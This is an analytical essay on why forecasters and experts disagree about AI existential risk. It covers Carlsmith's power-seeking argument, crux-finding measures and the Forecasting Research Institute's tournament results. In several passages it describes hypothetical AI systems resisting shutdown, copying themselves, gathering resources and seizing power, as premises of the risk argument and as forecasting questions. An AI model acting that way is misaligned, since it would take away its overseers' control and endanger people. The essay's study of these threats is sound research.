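# Whether disagreements about AI risk turn on philosophical or empirical questions

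## The disagreement and the kinds of question it could turn on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have given very different estimates of its probability. In April 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who thought the risk was small and eleven who thought it was large. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median skeptic initially put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while the median member of the concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure the spread of opinion in general, but informed people do hold both positions.

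Estimates from 2026 are also far apart. Evan Hubinger leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert on a panel run by the institute gave only a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a less severe event over a longer period.

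Some of the spread in public estimates arises only because people use the same words to mean different things. People in the field ask each other for their "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. When asked for his number in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The phrase mentions neither extinction nor a date, yet the Forecasting Research Institute later restated it as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Philosophers have complained of the same looseness in academic work, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction.

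The 2023 collaboration avoided most of this trouble by specifying a date and a definition. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or at least a million years with either world population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion. Both sides forecast the same event, so different meanings of "doom" cannot explain the gap between 0.1% and 25%.

### The case for AI risk in five steps

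Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument for concern as six premises. With the first two run together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Within some decades it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, and there are strong incentives to build them.
2. Aligned systems of this sort are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use.
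3. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people.
4. They succeed on such a scale that humanity as a whole loses power over its own future.
5. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about a 5% chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070.

A reader can reject the argument at any step. One person may think that the necessary technology is a century away, another that alignment will turn out to be ordinary engineering, and another that an AI would have no motive to take power, or that people would notice and stop it in time. The last step, that the outcome would be a catastrophe, is partly a matter of definition. If AI systems ruled over billions of comfortable but powerless people, this would be a catastrophe under Carlsmith's final premise but not under the 2023 definition.

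Because the probabilities multiply, moderate differences at each step can produce an enormous difference at the end. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 76% chance gets a total of about 25%, while someone who gives each step 25% gets about 0.1%. A threefold difference per step is therefore enough to reproduce the two medians of the 2023 collaboration. But two people could also agree on four of the steps and differ 250-fold on the fifth, or they could ignore the steps and start from a historical comparison. All of these routes can lead to the same final numbers, so comparing totals isn't enough to find the source of the disagreement.

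### Forecasters, experts and cruxes

Much of the research on this disagreement compares superforecasters with domain experts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in one large forecasting competition stayed open for 214 days. A domain expert works on the subject itself, though studies define experts differently. The experts in the institute's 2022 tournament included AI researchers at leading laboratories and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. Neither superforecasters nor domain experts have a track record on questions about 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone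 can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

One way to find where two people disagree is to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger question in dispute. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% but would lower that to 5% if researchers found a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals. Whether researchers will find one is then a crux for that person. It may not be a crux for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% because they think no AI could kill everybody, since such a method would barely change their estimate.

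So a question can divide two people without being a crux for either. They may disagree about whether AI will replace most programmers by 2029, even though neither would change their estimate of extinction risk whatever the answer. People also differ on whether to call very unlikely events cruxes. Some call any event a crux if it would greatly change their view, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a "red flag" and look for cruxes that matter in expectation, which depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would change someone's mind.

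### Four kinds of question

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible sources of the disagreement: misunderstanding between the two sides, different expectations for the period up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and different worldviews that reach beyond AI. The disagreement could also turn on strictly philosophical questions.

A **near-term empirical question** is one that events will settle by about 2030. An example is whether METR, an organisation that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body will find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A test result would settle this, provided both sides had agreed beforehand on what counts. The two sides can check whether their disagreement rests on such a question, without waiting for the answer, by each giving a conditional forecast, which is the probability of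 one event supposing that another has happened. If two people differ only over whether METR will report the finding, they should give about the same chance of catastrophe once both suppose that it has.

A **long-term empirical question** is also one that events will answer, but only later. An example is how many years will pass between the first AI that matches people at most cognitive work and the first that surpasses them at everything, including physical tasks. Before the answer is known, people can extrapolate carefully from trends and still disagree. The answer may also come too late for anyone to act on it.

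A **worldview question** is about which starting assumptions, comparisons, kinds of argument and authorities to trust when reasoning. One example is how much weight a forecaster should give to a theoretical argument with several steps about an event that has never happened before. No single observation would settle that. A record of how such arguments fared in the past would help, but people who disagree about a new argument can easily disagree about which past arguments resemble it.

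A **philosophical question** concerns concepts, minds, values or norms of reasoning, and observation alone would not settle it. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls a conversation in January 2025 in which a main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. Two people could watch the same system pursue an aim for a month, agree on everything it did, and still disagree about whether it wanted anything. To make progress, they would have to work out what wanting is, and then whether the danger depends on it.

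In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) offer another way to sort the material, dividing the premises people use in debates about AI into definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and evaluations. They match each kind of difference with a remedy, such as collecting data for differences over facts, a critical test for rival beliefs, and translation for differences in definitions. For differences in values, they expect bargaining to do more than information. This scheme separates definitions from values, which the heading "philosophical" lumps together. It has no separate category for worldview questions, probably because it classifies the premises of an argument, and people usually apply a rule about how far to trust long arguments without stating it as a premise.

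### Two hard cases

For years, the case that a very capable AI would seek power was almost entirely conceptual. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. An agent with nearly any goal is less likely to achieve that goal if someone switches it off, and more likely to achieve it with more money, computing power and influence. So it has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the thesis supports both the premise that misaligned systems will seek power and the premise that alignment is hard, because it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would be worthless.

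Readers can follow that reasoning without experiments, but it only supports a claim about what an agent has reason to do. There is danger only if the systems companies actually train are agents of this sort and act on such reasons, which can be tested by observation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into properties that researchers can look for in a model, such as whether it pursues goals consistently over long periods and whether it is aware of being in training or in deployment. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, has also made its case more empirical. Zershaaneh, who introduced its 2025 article on the subject, described the 2022 version as mostly theoretical and said the replacement draws on recent experiments. The article itself, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, says the evidence gives the concerns some support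 but is "far from definitive".

The question about power is therefore several questions. What follows from having a goal is a conceptual question. Whether present models resist shutdown under test conditions is a near-term empirical question. Whether far more capable systems will behave as present ones do is a long-term question, and how confidently to extrapolate from one to the other depends on worldview. Two people who say they disagree about "power-seeking" may agree on the conceptual question and differ only on the extrapolation. Some of the skeptics in 2023 took a position close to this. They accepted that the theory showed dangerous power-seeking was possible, but denied that it showed such behavior was likely.

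The other hard case is whether the rise of humans is a fair comparison for the rise of AI, which looks like a question of history. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group tended to start from this comparison, in which large mammals on most continents often died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Fossils and dating methods provide evidence of how many species disappeared and how soon after people came. Those are factual questions, and both sides could accept every figure.

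They would still have to decide whether AI belongs with those cases. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability, and the arrival of advanced AI fits into several. It is the appearance of a more capable kind of agent, like the arrival of humans, but also a general-purpose technology, like those of the Industrial Revolution, and a predicted technological disaster, like the chaos the Y2K bug was expected to cause. A forecaster who used the first class would start with a high probability of extinction, and one who used either of the others would start with a very low one. Even within the first class the choice of cases matters, since large mammals fared much worse than insects after humans arrived. More research on mammoths would not settle which class to use. The comparison has factual content, but whether it is fair is a worldview question.

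Worldview questions belong to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable. A dispute over reference classes is therefore philosophical if all of epistemology counts as philosophy, but someone who reserves the word for questions about minds, concepts and values may call it a dispute about forecasting method. So whether disagreements about AI risk are philosophical depends partly on where one draws this line. Separating worldview questions from questions about minds, concepts and values is useful in practice because habits of reasoning produce predictions, and people can compare the records of those predictions over the years. It is hard to see what record would show whether a machine has wants.

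### How likely, and what to do about it

A person's estimate of the risk does not determine what they want done. Hubinger gave the figure of over 10% in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported. Both take the danger of extinction seriously, but Coxon left the company while Hubinger leads a team there.

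People with low estimates differ among themselves in the same way. One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), tells readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* not to worry about extinction by 2030, but adds that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a long-standing skeptic about extinction scenarios, likewise distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in his November essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. One member of the skeptic group in 2023 held that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". Timing can matter more than the total probability. In an interview about the 2023 collaboration, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Luisa Rodriguez suggested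 that people who expect the danger late and people who expect it soon may want many of the same precautions, but with different urgency.

The size of the estimate still matters. Gowers argues that even a slight reduction in the risk would be worth mathematicians' effort, because lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. That reduction is 1/250 of the risk for someone who puts it at 25%, but all of the risk for someone who puts it at 0.1%, and no research programme could promise to remove all of it. The same work therefore looks much less valuable to the second person, and a measure with large downsides, such as a long halt to AI development, may look worse than the risk. Whether it does also depends on how well the measure would work, what people would lose by waiting, and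 how to weigh a small chance of losing everyone against smaller, nearly certain harms.

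## How to measure whether a question is a crux

One informal way to find a crux is through conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a method called double crux at its workshops. Two people who disagree about a statement, A, look for another statement, B, that they also disagree about and that both their views of A depend on. The person who believes A would give it up if they learned that B was false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if they learned that B was true.

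CFAR illustrates a double crux with a dispute over school uniforms. One person wants uniforms because they would make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is wishful thinking. If each would change their mind about uniforms on finding they were wrong about this effect, then whether uniforms have it is a double crux. The two can then look for evidence about it.

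To find a shared crux, two people who disagree first define their terms and pick a specific case, so that they don't argue about words. Each separately lists the beliefs that support their own view, and they compare lists. When they find a candidate, each imagines learning the answer and checks whether their view would change. The crux may turn out to be as hard to investigate as the original dispute, in which case they look for another that they can research or test. They can succeed without settling the original dispute. In *Double Crux*, Sabien describes the goal as agreement on the same if-then statements, such as that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. Sabien also notes that the method hasn't yet been formally studied.

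Double crux works most naturally for beliefs that people either hold or reject. In the 2023 collaboration, the median members of both groups thought that an existential catastrophe from AI would probably not happen, and their disagreement could matter even if no answer would reverse that belief. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used two measures of how far an answer would shift a probability. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their own forecast. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts, on average over the possible answers.

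### Value of information

Each participant gave three forecasts: the probability of the ultimate question (whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100), the probability of the crux, and the probability of catastrophe supposing that the crux happens. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for the probability of catastrophe if the crux doesn't happen. They calculated it, because the other three numbers fix it. A person's forecast today has to be the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

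u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀

Here u is today's forecast, c is the probability that the answer to the crux question is yes, u₁ is the forecast if the answer is yes, and u₀ is the forecast if it is no.

In their worked example, an imaginary forecaster called Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behavior aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and would put the risk at 28% if it did. The cases where AI does show this behavior therefore account for 0.35 × 28, or 9.8, of her 20 percentage points. The other 10.2 points must come from the cases where it doesn't, which have a 65% chance, so her forecast for those cases is 10.2 / 0.65, or 15.7%.

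Real forecasts don't always fit together like this. Someone who gives a crux a 10% chance and would put the risk at 50% if it happened cannot also put today's risk at 1%, since the "yes" cases alone contribute 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise such forecasts, then dropped 13 of 647 sets, six because the numbers were still impossible and seven because the calculated "no" forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Even a possible set can contain a sizeable error. If a person thinks a crux is 80% likely, a one-point error in their "yes" forecast moves the calculated "no" forecast by four points.

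The next step is to decide how large a change is. Percentage points are a poor unit when some people start at 0.1%, and Rosenberg and colleagues consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. They use the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose a person moves from an old forecast p to a new forecast q. By their new lights, they can expect q to score better than p by

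D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the forecast hasn't moved and grows as the forecast moves further. Value of information is its average over the two answers:

Value of information = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

In base-10 logarithms, the divergence is 0.00797 for Alice's move from 20% to 28% and 0.00267 for her move from 20% to 15.7%. Their weighted average, with weights of 35% and 65%, is about 0.0045.

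That number means little without something to compare it with. The most informative thing Alice could learn is whether AI will in fact cause a catastrophe. Alice gives this a 20% chance of being so, in which case the forecast would jump to 100%, and an 80% chance of not being so, in which case it would drop to zero. Put into the formula, this produces the maximum:

Maximum = −u × log(u) − (1 − u) × log(1 − u)

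*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related study of how to generate informative questions, points out that this maximum is the entropy of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of Alice's forecast is 0.217. Dividing 0.0045 by 0.217 gives 2.08%, so Alice can expect the answer about self-copying AI to remove about a fiftieth of their uncertainty about catastrophe. The percentage is the same whatever the base of the logarithm.

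The figure is only 2%, even though the answer would move Alice's forecast up by eight points or down by four, because it is measured against complete knowledge of what happens by 2100. Something people learn in 2030 will usually fall far short of that. Rosenberg and colleagues also give an example of a much better question. Someone whose forecast is 1% gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. The two resulting forecasts differ eightfold, but the question still captures only about 9.5% of the maximum.

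Expressing results as a percentage of the maximum also makes it possible to compare people who start far apart. The maximum is about 0.0034 for someone who starts at 0.1% and 0.244, or 71 times higher, for someone who starts at 25%. In raw numbers, almost any question looks unimportant to the skeptics because they are already nearly certain. The percentage removes that effect, but a score of 2% then represents much smaller movements in probability for a typical skeptic than for a typical member of the concerned group.

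### Value of discrimination

An answer can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. To measure the gap between forecasts a and b, Rosenberg and colleagues add the divergences in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a). Nobody knows which forecaster is right, so they count what each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. With a little algebra the sum becomes

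Gap = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The gap therefore depends both on how many points separate two people and on the ratio between their odds. Suppose a skeptic goes from 0.1% to 1% while a concerned person goes from 25% to 26%. The difference in points rises slightly, from 24.9 to 25, but one forecast is now 26 times the other instead of 250 times, and the gap on this logarithmic scale shrinks by 39%.

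Value of discrimination is the gap between two people's risk estimates today minus the average gap after the question is answered. It is positive for a convergent crux, whose answer should bring the two people closer, and negative for a divergent one, such as whether well-known alignment researchers will halve their estimates of the risk. Calculating the average requires a single probability for the crux, but the two people usually disagree about that too. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds as a compromise, which is the square root of the product of those odds.

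One worked example uses two real participants under the aliases Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a member of the concerned group. The crux is whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Blake gives this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which are odds of 0.176 and 0.460. The geometric mean of those odds is 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%.

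| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |
| Average after the answer | | | 21.7 | 0.4664 |
| Expected narrowing | | | 1.0 (4.6%) | 0.0264 (5.35%) |

If the answer were "yes", Yael and Blake would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried at all. A "no" would bring them closer, and because "no" is more than three times as likely as "yes" in the pooled forecast, the gap between them would shrink on average.

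Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would narrow by 5.35%, or 1.22 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.48. The percentage is right on the logarithmic scale, but averaging the gaps in points gives a narrowing of about 1.0 point, or 4.6%. They appear to have applied the logarithmic percentage to the gap in points, since 1.22 is almost exactly 5.35% of 22.7. Their main result, that this crux would remove about 5% of the disagreement, holds on either scale.

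With eleven people on each side, there were 121 possible pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked them by percentage narrowing on this question, and Blake and Yael fell in the middle, though they are not typical in every respect. Some other pairs would end up closer together than Blake and Yael, many would see no change, and a few would move apart.

### What no answer can do

A person whose forecasts are consistent with each other cannot expect their forecast to rise or fall on average. Today's forecast is already the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

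One skeptic in the study started with a forecast of 0.000001% and remarked on a call that events over the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing it, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that, if so, the forecast was already too low and should perhaps be ten times higher.

The same rule limits the probability a skeptic can give to a large change in their forecast. Suppose someone forecasts 0.1% and gives probability q to later forecasting more than 1%. Those cases add more than q × 1% to the average of their possible later forecasts, and the other cases can't add less than zero. The average has to equal 0.1%, so q must be below 10%. In general, nobody can give more than a one-in-k chance to their forecast rising k-fold. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of someone who forecasts one in a million, who can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever reaching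 0.1%.

Large falls in someone's estimated probability of catastrophe are easier to expect than large rises. Someone at 25% could consistently think they had a 75% chance of ending at 1% or below, as long as they expected to be close to certain of catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. But someone at 0.1% can give themselves at most a 0.4% chance of reaching 25%. So skeptics who say that probably nothing before 2030 will move them far aren't necessarily being stubborn, because anyone who starts at 0.1% has to say this to be consistent. Their saying so isn't evidence that 0.1% was a reasonable starting point.

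There is also a limit on how far an answer can bring two people together: if they give a crux the same probability, they cannot expect its answer to shrink the gap in points between them. Call the shared probability c, and let g₁ and g₀ be the concerned person's forecast minus the skeptic's if the answer is yes or no. Each person's forecast today is the weighted average of their own conditional forecasts, so the gap today is

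c × g₁ + (1 − c) × g₀

If the concerned person would remain more worried after either answer, g₁ and g₀ are both positive. This expression is then also the average gap after the answer, so the expected change is zero. If one answer would make the other person more worried, either g₁ or g₀ is negative and partly cancels the other in today's gap. The average gap afterwards uses their absolute values, which don't cancel, so it is larger than today's.

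For example, suppose that both people give a crux a 20% chance of happening, and that the concerned person would fall from 25% to 5% if it happened. That person must rise to 30% if it doesn't. If the skeptic stays at 0.1% throughout, the gap has a 20% chance of shrinking to 4.9 points and an 80% chance of growing to 29.9. The average is 24.9 points, the same as the starting gap. The expected gap cannot shrink under the logarithmic measure either, because the divergence between two averaged forecasts is never larger than the average of the divergences.

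A convergent crux must therefore be a question whose answer the two people predict differently. CFAR's informal method likewise requires the two people to disagree about B as well as A.

Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a hypothetical, nearly perfect convergent crux. One person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an enormous acceleration of economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but the first gives that acceleration a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether the acceleration happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement, because they agree on what either outcome would imply about the risk and disagree only on how likely the acceleration is.

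The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably won't find any single question that does much to close the gap, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed. This tendency is plausible, especially after weeks of discussion, but it can have exceptions. As the growth example illustrates, one question can account for almost the whole gap if two people hold very different views about its answer.

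### Splitting a gap in two

The same numbers can show how much of a disagreement comes from a particular question. Yael's forecast is higher than Blake's partly because Yael thinks the METR finding is more likely, and partly because Yael would be more worried than Blake whatever METR found.

If Yael adopted Blake's 15% for the crux but kept the conditional forecasts of 30.5% and 19.4%, Yael's overall forecast would be 0.15 × 30.5 + 0.85 × 19.4, or about 21.1%. This is a drop of 1.8 points, which is how much of the gap is due to their different expectations about METR. The other 20.9 points come from their different conditional forecasts.

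The split depends on who adopts whose number. If Blake takes Yael's 31.5% instead, Blake's forecast rises by about 0.004 points, because the finding would barely change it. Different expectations about METR thus account for between almost nothing and 8% of the gap, so at least 92% of it would remain if Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the finding is.

This also explains why the expected narrowing depends on whose probability one uses. Using Yael's own 31.5%, the gap should stay practically the same. Using Blake's 15%, it should shrink by 1.8 points, because Blake thinks Yael will probably see no such finding and become less worried. The narrowing of about 1.0 point uses the compromise probability of 22.17%.

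The split can only rule out a particular question as the main source of a disagreement, so the disagreement that remains may still be empirical. Blake and Yael could differ over other facts, such as how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone or how well governments would respond, and these differences would affect their conditional forecasts. One could choose one of these questions as the next crux and repeat the calculation, much as two people using double crux move from B to C.

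Some of the remainder may come from people reading the same question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. A person who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while a person who doesn't may picture a laboratory result that only technically meets the question's criteria. Their conditional forecasts would be far apart, although both might react the same way to any actual event.

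### What the measures leave out

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants about one crux at a time, so their results don't show how people would react to several surprises together. Readers therefore can't simply add the percentages for separate questions. For example, if METR found that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, that would also make it more likely that AI systems can write and deploy other AI systems on their own. Someone who had already reacted to the first discovery might have little reason to react to the second.

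Testing beliefs one at a time can also miss beliefs that matter in combination. CFAR mentions people who have no single crux but perhaps eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough to sustain their conclusion. Such a person could lose any three of these beliefs without changing their mind, but not four.

McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions combine several conditions. They asked superforecasters to forecast entire scenarios, each a set of yes-or-no answers to four questions, and the probability of extinction in each. Four questions produce 16 scenarios, but the 37 questions in the 2023 collaboration would produce more than 130 billion, so researchers have to choose in advance which combinations to ask about.

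Both measures also give little weight to red flags, the events that would greatly change a person's view but that the person considers very unlikely. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would raise that to 1.3% after some disaster, but gives the disaster only a 0.25% chance. The question of whether the disaster will happen then scores less than 1% of the maximum value of information, even though the disaster would raise the skeptic's estimate thirteenfold. Such a low score is reasonable for predicting how much the skeptic's view will change, but misleading for learning what would persuade the skeptic or what the two sides would do if the disaster happened.

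Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated value of information using one group's reactions and the other group's probability for the crux. With the skeptics' reactions and the concerned group's probability, this in effect estimates how much the concerned group should expect the skeptics to learn. For the METR question, the skeptics' median value of information becomes about 120 times larger, and the question moves from eighth to second place in their ranking. The increase comes entirely from the probability of the finding, for which the median was 1% among the skeptics and 25% in the concerned group. So a low score can mean either that an event wouldn't change a person's view much or just that they don't expect it to happen.

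Finally, a conditional forecast reflects both what an event would cause and what it would be evidence of. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants answered by imagining everything else that would probably be true in a world where the crux had happened. Suppose a participant would be more worried about AI if the United States passed a set of strict AI regulations by 2030. They may think the regulations would make AI safer, but that Congress would pass them only after something alarming had happened. Another participant might give the same forecast because they think the regulations would do harm. Both measures would be identical for the two participants, although only the first would want Congress to pass the regulations.

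## Two studies in which experts and forecasters argued for weeks

The 2023 collaboration was the Forecasting Research Institute's second attempt to have people argue at length about AI risk and quantify their views. The first was a larger tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and also covered nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Its experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI at the end, and the institute designed the second study to find out why.

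### The 2022 tournament

Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on both studies, explained the motive for the tournament in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris. The philosopher Toby Ord had published estimates of the main risks to humanity in his book *The Precipice*, and many people cited them, but they were one person's opinion. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock couldn't find a survey in which a large group of experts had answered the same precisely defined questions about all these risks. Writing the definitions alone for the tournament took about six months.

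The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the last two numbers, but it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. About 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists, and Karger recalls only about ten nuclear risk specialists.

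The tournament had four stages. First, participants made forecasts alone. Next, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the institute merged these into mixed teams so that the two sides would argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe, reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on it.

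Everyone had to forecast whether AI and the other threats would cause extinction or a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost, and some people answered all of them. In the tournament, "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000 and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The 2023 definition of existential catastrophe falls between these in severity, so forecasts from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

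The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and made accurate forecasts. According to Hadshar, the explanations were meant to make other people's forecasts more accurate, which is a stricter test than persuading them. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the people who made them.

For dates after 2030, the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were. For example, someone might think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but expect the typical superforecaster to say 1% and the typical expert 4%. That person's score would depend on how close 1% and 4% were to what those groups actually said, and the 10% would not affect it.

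Feedback on long-range forecasts comes too slowly to be useful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, therefore proposes to supplement ordinary scoring with reciprocal scoring, a test of how well people predict each other's judgments. If the other participants are careful and well informed, predicting their answers takes much of the same research as working out the truth. But careful people can share a mistake, and the method then rewards whoever predicts it. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who do well on reciprocal scoring also forecast short-range events well. It is unknown whether this extends to events decades away.

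### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows on AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in that field.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Experts' forecast divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
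| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0 | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results in 2023, says that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That comparison is in percentage points. In ratios, they were about as far apart on nuclear war as on AI, since the experts on each subject gave between seven and eight times the superforecasters' probability of extinction.

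On either scale, experts and superforecasters agree only about natural causes, such as asteroid impacts. Karger takes this as evidence that experts neither give higher numbers for everything nor handle tiny probabilities worse than superforecasters do. But this is only one case, and an easy one. Anyone can look up a reasonable starting figure based on millions of years of evidence on asteroid impacts, and nothing similar exists for AI or nuclear war.

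The comparison on biological risk is based on a quicker survey that the institute ran after the tournament, because the tournament's funders worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous information. The superforecasters' medians for natural and engineered pathogens add up to a 1.8% chance of catastrophe and about a 0.012% chance of extinction by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues say that experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for extinction from pathogens, but the difference was much more pronounced for AI.

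Superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but five times as likely to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They differed only on how to spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. In that case, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in the survey after the tournament. The eightfold difference in the groups' extinction estimates therefore had little effect on where each would spend additional money.

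According to the institute's announcement, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise report that neither side materially moved the other on the questions about risk in four months of discussion. Karger says the institute couldn't measure convergence on the 45 shorter-run questions because it had too little data from the start of the tournament to compare with the end.

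Unlike the 2023 announcement, the journal version offers a psychological explanation for why forecasts moved so little. It also reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Their overestimates may help explain why, in the reciprocal scoring, people who were good at predicting others tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Hadshar reports that among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, lower than that of superforecasters as a whole. The better forecasters may have seen less danger, but that top fifth was only five people, and anyone who assumed that others shared their alarm would have predicted numbers that were too high and lost points for it. Superforecasters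 also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, since the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

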